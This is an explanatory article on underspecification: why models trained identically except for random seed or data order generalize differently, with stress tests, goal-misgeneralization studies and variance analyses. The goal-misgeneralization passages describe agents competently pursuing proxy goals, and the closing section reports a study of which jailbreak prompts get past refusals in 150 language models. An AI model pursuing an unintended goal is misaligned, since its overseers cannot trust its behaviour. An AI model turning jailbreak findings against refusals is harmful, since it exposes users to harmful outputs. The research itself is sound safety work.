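# Random seeds, data order and learned goals: how identically trained models come to behave differently

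## What identical training leaves undecided

Two machine learning models can be trained by the same procedure on the same data, perform equally well on tests, and still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. This happens when several rules fit the training data equally well. Chance details, such as the random numbers a network starts from or the order of its training examples, then determine which rule a model learns. Many of the resulting differences are harmless, but they matter for safety when training leaves a model's goal undecided, because a developer then cannot tell from good training results whether the model has the intended goal or a different one.

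### Runs, seeds and test sets

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The weights before training are the network's initialization, and they usually come from a random number generator. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss (a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats thousands or millions of times. The data order is the order in which the program uses the examples, normally a random shuffle. The architecture, data, settings and procedure together make up the training pipeline. A run is one execution of the pipeline from start to finish, and it produces one model.

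A computer's random numbers come from a fixed formula that begins with a single number, the random seed. Changing the seed changes both the initialization and the shuffle. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs of a language model at each of five sizes, keeping the code, data and settings the same and varying only the seed. Even a fixed seed may not fully determine the trained model. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) counts hardware among the arbitrary influences on it.

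Developers normally measure a model's in-distribution performance by testing it on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Good results on these examples guarantee little about performance on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data in some relevant way, such as a new camera, an unfamiliar accent or a rearranged maze. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings from the same collection, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The model with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

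Averages can hide disagreement on in-distribution data too. Accuracy in van der Wal and colleagues' runs was largely stable across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement probably comes from small models guessing on questions they cannot answer, rather than from their having learned different rules.

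### Underspecification

The standard name for this condition, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equivalently strong test performance. The 2020 version of the paper defines this formally. Let $R(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$, meaning its average loss on inputs from the training distribution, and let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of available models whose risk is at or near the lowest achievable. The pipeline returns one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$, and the selection is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on choices that don't affect the risk. This matters only if the members behave differently in deployment. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed in image, medical and language pipelines,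 properties that matter in use also changed.

A system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations has the same character, and a model with two weights is enough to show it. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1, and let the correct answer $y$ always equal $x_1$. In the training data, $x_2$ happens to equal $x_1$ every time. The model computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and the loss is the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$. Because the two features agree throughout training, $f(x) = (w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$, so the loss is zero whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The weights (1, 0) follow the first feature and (0, 1) follow the second. A half-and-half split also gives zero loss, and so does (3, −2). More data of the same sort will never separate them.

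On an input where the features disagree, with $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the correct answer is +1 and the model outputs $w_1 - w_2$. Two runs with different starting weights go as follows.

| | Starting weights | Weights after training | Training loss | Output when the features part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | +0.4 |
| Run B | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | −0.6 |

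If the sign of the output is the decision, run A gets the new case right and run B gets it wrong. The slope of the loss is $2(f(x)-y)\,x_1$ for the first weight and $2(f(x)-y)\,x_2$ for the second, and these are equal whenever $x_1 = x_2$. Each training step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays at its starting value. That difference is the output on the new case, so the initial weights determine how each run decides it.

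The same holds for linear regression with any number of weights. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that gradient descent does not change the component of the weights that the data do not constrain, so that component keeps its initial value. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) describes the same result as gradient descent ending at the zero-loss solution closest to where it started. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves this for training on one example at a time, provided the steps are small, so data order does not affect where the two-weight model ends up. In deep networks, however, an example's effect on each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so early examples change the effect of later ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found data order about as influential as initialization.

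Underspecified problems also occur outside neural networks, and D'Amour and colleagues give epidemic forecasting as an example. A simple epidemic model has a daily transmission rate $\beta$ and a duration of infection $D$, and early in an outbreak cases grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day infection and a rate of 0.7 with a two-day infection both give growth of about 0.2 per day. Early case counts would look the same in both cases, but under the standard equations the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30 percent in the first and under 5 percent in the second. The forecast therefore depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

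### Structural failure, and bias that every run shares

If we add one mislabelled example to the two-weight model's training data, in which the features differ ($x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$) and the label is −1, zero loss requires $w_1 - w_2 = -1$ as well as $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Only (0, 1) satisfies both, so every run that trains to zero loss learns the wrong rule, whatever its seed.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. In their dermatology example, if doctors tend to mark suspicious lesions with surgical ink before photographing them, a classifier that treats ink as a sign of cancer will predict the training labels better than one that ignores it. Good in-distribution performance then conflicts with the desired behaviour, and training with more seeds will only produce more models that rely on ink. The developer has to change the data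 or the objective. In an underspecified pipeline, the desired model is also in $\mathcal{F}^*$, so a further requirement or a better test could in principle pick it out without reducing training performance.

If a defect appears under some seeds and not others, that is good evidence of underspecification, meaning that the training data did not determine which rule the model would learn. A defect that appears in every run could reflect either underspecification or structural failure, because training can consistently favor one solution even when the data allow several. Suppose the second feature takes the values +2 and −2, and again always matches the first in sign. The training data still do not favor the second feature, since the weights (1, 0) give zero loss. But the slope for the second weight is now twice as large, so training from weights near zero ends near (0.2, 0.4), and the output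 is about −0.6 when the first feature is +1 and the second is −2. Practically every run with a small initialization therefore relies on the wrong feature. Such a tendency is usually called an inductive bias, and every run in a set can share it. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that training taught the intended rule.

### Goals, capabilities and other differences

Training may leave open which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent shared its world with an expert bot that visited the spheres in that order, so "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the bot" produced the same path. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed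 it, steering competently around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, even though its observations included those penalties.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal out of distribution even though training rewarded the intended one. When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view upside down, it lost capability instead, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. Under their definition of goal misgeneralization, the model must still be capable of what the intended goal demands in the new setting, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. An agent that loses capability usually scores around zero, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can score much lower.

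"Follow the bot" is a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise using a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in one corner. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every optimal way of reaching the corner is also an optimal way of reaching the cheese. Training on such a maze gives no signal against the proxy, however often it is repeated. Real training also stops short of the optimum. With total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose training accepts any behaviour whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mazes are distinguishing, then training will accept some policy that pursues the corner in every maze. At a tolerance of 0.01, including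 one distinguishing maze in every hundred may therefore not be enough to rule out the proxy.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it. According to Shah and colleagues, that depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initialization, which the seed determines. Different seeds don't always lead to different behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end. This misgeneralization was consistent across several seeds, much as in the version of the two-weight model with the larger second feature.

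Nobody observes such a goal directly. A learned objective is the goal that best describes what a model competently pursues, and researchers infer it from behaviour. Shah and colleagues ask only whether the behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and do not require any internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues put the inference in probabilities. They first ask whether a goal-seeking agent explains the observed path $\tau$ better than an unoptimized mechanism does. If so, the probability of each candidate reward function $R$ is

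$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,p(R).$$

Several goals may explain the same path equally well. An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall there, and the researchers needed further experiments before they favoured "move right".

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. Language models are an especially hard case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer can often infer a dog's beliefs from its behavior because its drives are fairly obvious, whereas a language model's beliefs and goals are both in doubt. These are fair objections to treating a learned objective as an object inside the network, but they matter less when comparing runs. If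 one model goes to the coin and an identically trained model runs to the wall, in level after level, then "seeks the coin" and "seeks the wall" predict different behavior, which is enough for measuring variation.

Comparing two models' internal representations is not obviously a quicker way to tell whether they learned different goals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost identical output probabilities even when their internal representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. Different representations therefore don't prove that two models behave differently, let alone that they have different goals.

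Many behavioural differences between runs are not differences in goals. Ginjala and colleagues' six speech models all transcribe speech, but some transcribe unfamiliar speakers badly. Two chatbots may differ in the length of their answers or how often they use lists. Even a higher rate of refusals could come from applying the same rule with a more cautious threshold. Models can be said to have different goals only if they remain competent and their choices consistently fit different aims across a range of new situations.

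### Why low loss does not fix a language model's behaviour

Even unlimited training text does not determine how a language model will complete every prompt, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its loss measures how well those probabilities match real text, averaged over the text that occurs. A prompt that never occurs does not affect this average, so two models with exactly the same loss may complete it in entirely different ways. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of data singles out one model.

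Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on a toy language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as *aabb*. Two rules define the language. The numbers of a's and b's match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* already breaks the rule about order. A model may still follow the matching rule and add *bb*, or it may not, and the loss is the same either way. Averaged over 20 seeds, the models completed 43.7 percent of such prompts in line with the matching rule. The researchers also gave other models extra training on these prompts, either helpful or misleading, and those models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the matching rule at very different rates. Because the 43.7 percent is an average, it could come from 20 similar models or from a mixture of models that nearly always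 follow the rule and models that hardly ever do.

Hardly any prompt is strictly impossible in real text, but average loss is still a weak check on how a model handles rare ones. Suppose one token in a million falls in some rare kind of situation, and there a model gives the right continuation a probability of one in a thousand, where a better model would give it a probability close to one. The error adds about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the loss each time it occurs, and so raises the average loss by about 0.000007. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs of a language model with 300 million weights, which is over a thousand times as much. Ordinary variation between seeds would therefore hide a serious fault in rare situations. In a related result, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily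 close to a distribution that supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and still lack that ability.

There is also evidence from trained language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same loss after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, can perform differently on later tasks. Those differences followed training time, training algorithm and model size, so they show that models with equal loss can vary, but not that changing the seed alone makes them vary. The mathematical argument has the same limit, because ordinary training might produce much the same model every time even though many models fit equally well.

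How much identically trained models differ in practice therefore has to be measured, for goals, refusals and misaligned behaviour as well as for accuracy. A second question is whether the variation comes from the initialization, the data order, a particular stage of training, or some combination of these. A third is whether developers can use the variation by training several models and treating disagreement between them as a sign that one has learned the wrong goal, although models with a shared bias may all agree on the same wrong goal.

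## Building tests on which the candidate rules disagree

A hundred models from one pipeline will look alike on any test where the rules they might have learned give the same answers. In the two-weight model, the runs could differ only on inputs where the two features had opposite signs. A seed sweep, which trains one pipeline several times with different seeds, therefore reveals nothing about the learned rules until someone finds such inputs. An evaluation built from them is called a stress test.

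In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *does*) to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the actual rule of English. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The stress test used statements on which the rules disagree, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

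Every model scored 100 percent on the ordinary test. On the stress test, a model scores 100 percent if it follows the English rule and 0 if it follows the first-auxiliary rule. A model that produced gibberish would also score 0, so the tester has to check that the wrong answers are the ones the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

### From a suspected rule to a scored test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They first named three wrong rules that a model might learn. The broadest is lexical overlap, under which a premise implies any sentence made up of its words. The other two are special cases of it. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the other, it is a complete grammatical unit within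 the premise.

They then checked whether the training data would discourage a model from learning these rules. In MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for this task, 2,158 training examples supported the overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle them with a separate rule about negation. The training data therefore penalized the overlap rule only slightly.

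The researchers then built the test, called HANS. For each rule, they wrote ten sentence templates, five on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. For instance, "The lawyer by the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran", though the premise contains those words in that order.

The examples on which the wrong rule succeeds are a check on capability. A model that follows the wrong rule will score near 100 percent on those and near 0 on the others, while a model that guesses will score about half on both. The researchers also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction, so that they would not mistake unfamiliarity with the grammar for use of a wrong rule. They tested four models, including BERT, a language model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for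 particular tasks. All four were nearly perfect where the wrong rules worked and mostly scored below 10 percent where those rules failed. An equivalent test for an agent would move the cheese away from its usual corner of the maze and check that the agent can still find its way around.

The scoring method can also affect the results. MNLI has three labels (implied, contradicted and neutral) and HANS has two, so the researchers merged "contradicted" and "neutral" into "not implied". They also tried adding the probabilities of the merged labels, which made little difference. It could have made a large difference, however, and testers who pick the scoring method after seeing the results can find variation almost anywhere. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that left out the requested answer line 70 percent of the time, although its reasoning was present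 and in the right language. Testers who scored only that line would mistake a formatting habit for a lack of ability.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and they used all three in their 2020 experiments. In each experiment, they trained models that differed only in seed or a similarly small choice, confirmed that the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, and then compared them on the stress test.

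A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups and scores each group separately. In one study, researchers fine-tuned ten models to recognize skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type. The models differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but scores on small groups are noisier. The researchers therefore shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the spread again. For random groups the size of skin type IV (798 images), the spread was as large as for the real group only 3 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for type II (437 images). Only the type IV result is much evidence of a real difference between the models.

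In a shifted test, the inputs come from a different source or have been systematically altered. The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained from scratch on the ImageNet photo collection, and 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning. One shifted test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation to the ordinary test images. The other, ObjectNet, has new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

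| | Ordinary test | Pixelation | Changed contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 runs | 75.9 (0.11) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT, 30 runs | 86.2 (0.09) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied over 20 times as much between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, and the ratio was similar for BiT on images with changed contrast. The increase was much smaller on ObjectNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted which runs would do best on the corrupted images, so choosing the run with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

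Shifted tests show that models differ, but often not which rules they follow. A contrastive test is more specific because it changes one thing about an input and measures how the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues used this kind of test on networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the ordinary test. Because a network might rely on when doctors order blood tests instead of on the patient's condition, the researchers shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests that do not bear directly on the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in seed responded very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. The test does not fully separate the timing of orders from the patient's condition,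 since kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests carry some medical information.

The text experiments were also contrastive. The researchers tested whether 100 BERT models, fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this across occupations and compared each model's preferences with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and was only weakly related to accuracy on the ordinary task.

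### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known result of this kind is from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the data order and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On the ordinary test, all the models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same label to an average of 93.1 percent of the examples.

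On HANS the models still agreed wherever the overlap rule gives the right answer. Where it fails, they came apart.

| Premise and hypothesis (the first never implies the second) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
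| The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The range from 4 to 76 percent is the widest of HANS's 30 categories, so it overstates the typical variation. But sampling error is too small to explain it. With 1,000 examples and an average accuracy of 41 percent, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, and the actual standard deviation was 18.

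Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain where the rest comes from. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if not. The variance of accuracy $A$ over $n$ examples is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\right).$$

The first sum measures how unstable each answer is individually, and the second measures how far answers change together. Zhou and colleagues trained several kinds of model ten times each and found that the second sum dominates on unstable test sets. We would expect this if runs learn different rules, because one rule determines many answers. It also means that 1,000 sentences from one template are closer to a single question than to 1,000 separate ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two sums separately and writing more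 varied tests.

### Reading a uniform drop and a fan of results

A structural failure should lower every run's score on a stress test by a similar amount, while underspecification should make the scores vary widely between runs. The BERT models show both patterns, with widely varying scores on the preposition sentences and uniformly poor scores on the passives.

The fan is easier to interpret than a uniform drop, which can also come from a shared bias, as it did in Qin and colleagues' work on English questions. When the training data contained no statements with a clause in the middle, like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 seeds failed to learn the English rule, even though it fitted every training question. When the researchers added such statements for the models to copy, without turning them into questions, most runs learned the rule. With a mixture of sentence types, some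 runs settled on one rule and some on the other. The pattern across seeds therefore depended on the training data, even though none of that data directly showed which rule was right.

Network size can also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used the same task with 80 seeds. Most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, while three-layer models trained on the same mixture clustered around 70 percent.

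To find out whether a uniform drop is structural, a developer can remove the suspect cue or add examples that contradict it, and then retrain. If performance on the ordinary test doesn't fall, the data never required the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues tried a preliminary version of this with the kidney model. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

Scores can also change within a single run. Some of Qin and colleagues' models swung between high and low stress-test accuracy throughout training, while their ordinary accuracy stayed flat. A difference between two finished models may therefore partly reflect when training stopped. Testing several saved versions from each run would show whether it does.

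A high score on such a test also needs checking, because a model that hasn't learned the right rule may still avoid the wrong one. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, re-analysed the 100 BERT models and found that those which avoided one of HANS's wrong rules tended to do worse on the ordinary test. That rule treats any complete clause within the premise as implied, and a model has to recognize clauses to apply it, so the models that seemed better on HANS had probably failed to learn the grammar.

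The same re-analysis largely supports the original finding. The models fell into two groups, and the 12 in the smaller group seemed to ignore syntax, averaging 10 percent on the overlap examples compared with 30 percent for the rest. The groups also differed slightly on the ordinary test, at 83.9 and 84.4 percent, so ordinary accuracy gave some information about the split. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the groups also differ internally, mainly in the later layers. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, did better on the overlap examples and showed no clear grouping.

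Evidence from larger models and from medicine is thinner. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights. Two scored near 76 and one scored 68.7, a bigger gap than any change to the data or recipe produced. Three runs are too few to show how often such a drop occurs. In medical imaging, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, 2025) collected standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024, on scores from 0 to 1. These figures come from overall scores on small test sets, and the researchers expect variation within patient groups to be more of a problem.

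### Rules that nobody suspected

HANS worked because its authors guessed correctly what models might be doing. A model that passes has avoided three mistakes, but it may still follow another wrong rule that nobody has thought of. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another, since scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated across D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models for language inference. I think the need to guess the wrong rules in advance is the main weakness of this approach, and it is worse for goals than for grammar, where linguists have catalogued many of the likely errors.

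Even when a test separates the models, they may not differ in the way it was designed to measure. Juneja and colleagues also studied models that detect duplicate questions, and tested them on sentences with scrambled word order. The models again formed two groups, but ordinary accuracy tracked the grouping better than scores on the scrambled sentences did. The researchers concluded that sensitivity to word order may not be the real difference between the groups.

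One response is to look for the cue in the model instead of guessing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on planted cues and then applied three types of explanation method, including the common one that highlights influential parts of an image. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting also sometimes pointed to cues a model was not using. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, found that such explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown cues. Both results can be true, since a statistical comparison may pick up a signal that a person looking at the explanations would miss.

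Automatic methods also need assumptions. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), some rely on an expert to judge which features are spurious, and others assume that the training data include a few examples without the misleading cue. The second assumption is false in the case that matters most here, where the cue and the intended feature coincide in every training example.

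More recent tools do somewhat better on planted cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) built training sets with five misleading background sounds, and the models came to rely on four of them. Its method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". A tester could follow up on that vague description by adding and removing various continuous sounds and checking whether the model's answers change.

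## Choosing what to rerun: pretraining, fine-tuning, initialization or data order

How much models' stress-test scores vary depends on which part of training the developer repeated. The 100 BERT models in the previous section all started from the same pretrained weights, so their scores cannot show how much repeating pretraining would have changed the results. A language model developer can repeat both pretraining and post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests), or only post-training. In the most detailed comparison so far, repeating only post-training cost about a twenty-fifth as much as repeating both, but it missed most of the variation in which requests a model refuses.

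### What can differ between two runs

Training has sources of randomness besides initialization and data order. Many pipelines use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, and image pipelines often crop or flip the training pictures at random.

In reinforcement learning, chance also affects the training data. The model samples actions or answers at random, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. A lucky early success makes similar attempts more common, so two runs may soon be learning from quite different data.

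Hardware is a less obvious source of variation between runs. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. The order affects the total because the processor rounds each intermediate result. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

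A single seed does not always control all of these choices. For the image-and-text models in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initialization and dropout but was not passed to the program that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the published spread does not include any effect of reshuffling. It helps to check what a seed controls before interpreting a seed sweep.

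### Nested designs and variance components

To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers can use a nested design, in which every data recipe (a training corpus with its filtering and mixing choices) has several pretraining runs, and every pretraining run has several post-training runs. Let $y_{ijk}$ be a measured behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests refused, for recipe $i$, pretraining run $j$ and post-training run $k$. The usual model is

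$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + c_{ijk}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the recipe, $b_{ij}$ is the effect of the pretraining run and $c_{ijk}$ is the effect of the post-training run. The three variances on the right are the variance components, and dividing each by the total gives its share of the variance. The last component also includes sampling noise, because a test uses a limited number of prompts and answers.

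The variance among post-training runs of one pretrained model estimates $\sigma_c^2$. If each pretrained model has $K$ post-training runs, the averages of those $K$ runs have variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2/K$ across pretrained models from the same recipe. Subtracting $\sigma_c^2/K$ leaves an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$. Without the subtraction, some of the variation from post-training would count as variation from pretraining.

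In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one on a new geometric task. The final pretraining losses fell within a 5 percent band, but accuracy on combinations of cities not covered in fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

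They then picked 43 of the pretraining seeds at random and fine-tuned each model ten times. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model, and the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6 percent of the variance. That share was 89.9 percent in another experiment, which used seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning runs each. But the researchers had chosen those seven to span the range from best to worst, which inflates the differences between pretraining seeds, so the random sample gives the better estimate.

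A variance share can also hide the fact that fine-tuning results vary more for some models than for others. In the grid of seven, the two worst models never got above 10 percent in any fine-tuning run, while one borderline model ranged from 9 to 31 percent. Repeating only fine-tuning would have made the result look stable for the first two and unstable for the third.

Yang and Park also found differences between pretraining seeds in language models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs at two of the five model sizes on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They then tested whether the models could combine two facts to say which country a person lives in. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across runs with 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent across runs with 410 million. They fine-tuned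 each model only once in this comparison, so some of the range may come from fine-tuning.

### Refusals in 150 language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied a three-level design to safety behaviour. They took three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes from DataDecide, a public collection of language models with one billion weights. They then gave all 75 models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

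The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 prompts written to get around refusals of harmful requests. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's refusal profile is its list of refusal rates, one per prompt. Two models' profiles are highly correlated if the models tend to refuse the same prompts.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even the profiles of two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers therefore divided the raw correlation $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's profile would agree with a second one from the same model. On one recipe, models that shared a pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. With $\rho$ at about 0.945, the corrected value is 0.984.

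Across all recipes, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Changing the pretraining seed but keeping the recipe lowered the correlation by 0.173, to 0.811. Changing the recipe as well lowered it by only 0.032 more, to 0.779. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

The results differ for the overall refusal rate, where the data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. Both results can be true because a correlation ignores a model's average. Suppose one model refuses three prompts 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, and another refuses them 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time. Their profiles correlate perfectly, though the second model refuses 50 percent more often overall. A third model with rates of 60, 40 and 20 percent has the same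 average as the first but the opposite profile.

More formally, let $v_{mp}$ be the refusal rate of model $m$ on prompt $p$, and write

$$v_{mp} = \mu + A_m + D_p + S_{mp}.$$

$A_m$ is how far the model's average lies from the overall average, $D_p$ is how readily models in general refuse the prompt, and $S_{mp}$ is what remains, the model's own pattern. The 49, 32 and 19 percent are shares of the variance of $A_m$, while the correlations depend only on $D_p$ and $S_{mp}$. Even models from different recipes correlate at 0.779, because models in general refuse some prompts more readily than others.

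If the profiles all have roughly the same variance, we can convert the correlations into comparable shares. The part that differs between models is then $1 - 0.779 = 0.221$ of the total, and each successive drop in correlation is a share of that part.

| Source of the difference | Which prompts a model refuses | How often it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | about 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | about 78% | 32% |
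| Post-training seed | about 7% | 19% |

Plausibly, the corpus affects how often a model refuses overall, while chance differences between pretraining runs affect which requests are exceptions. However, the shares for the overall rate are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe and 16 to 59 percent for the pretraining run, so the data do not establish which matters more. The 25 recipes also come from only five families of source data, and corpora that differed more would probably have a larger effect.

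The result for refusal profiles is much firmer. The gap between models that share a pretraining run and those that share only a recipe was 0.171 on the main recipe, 0.204 for models with 150 million weights and 0.211 for models with 300 million. The gap hardly changed when Chang and colleagues used different safety examples in post-training. They could also use a model's refusal profile to identify its pretraining run among all 75 candidates every time, and 98 percent of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

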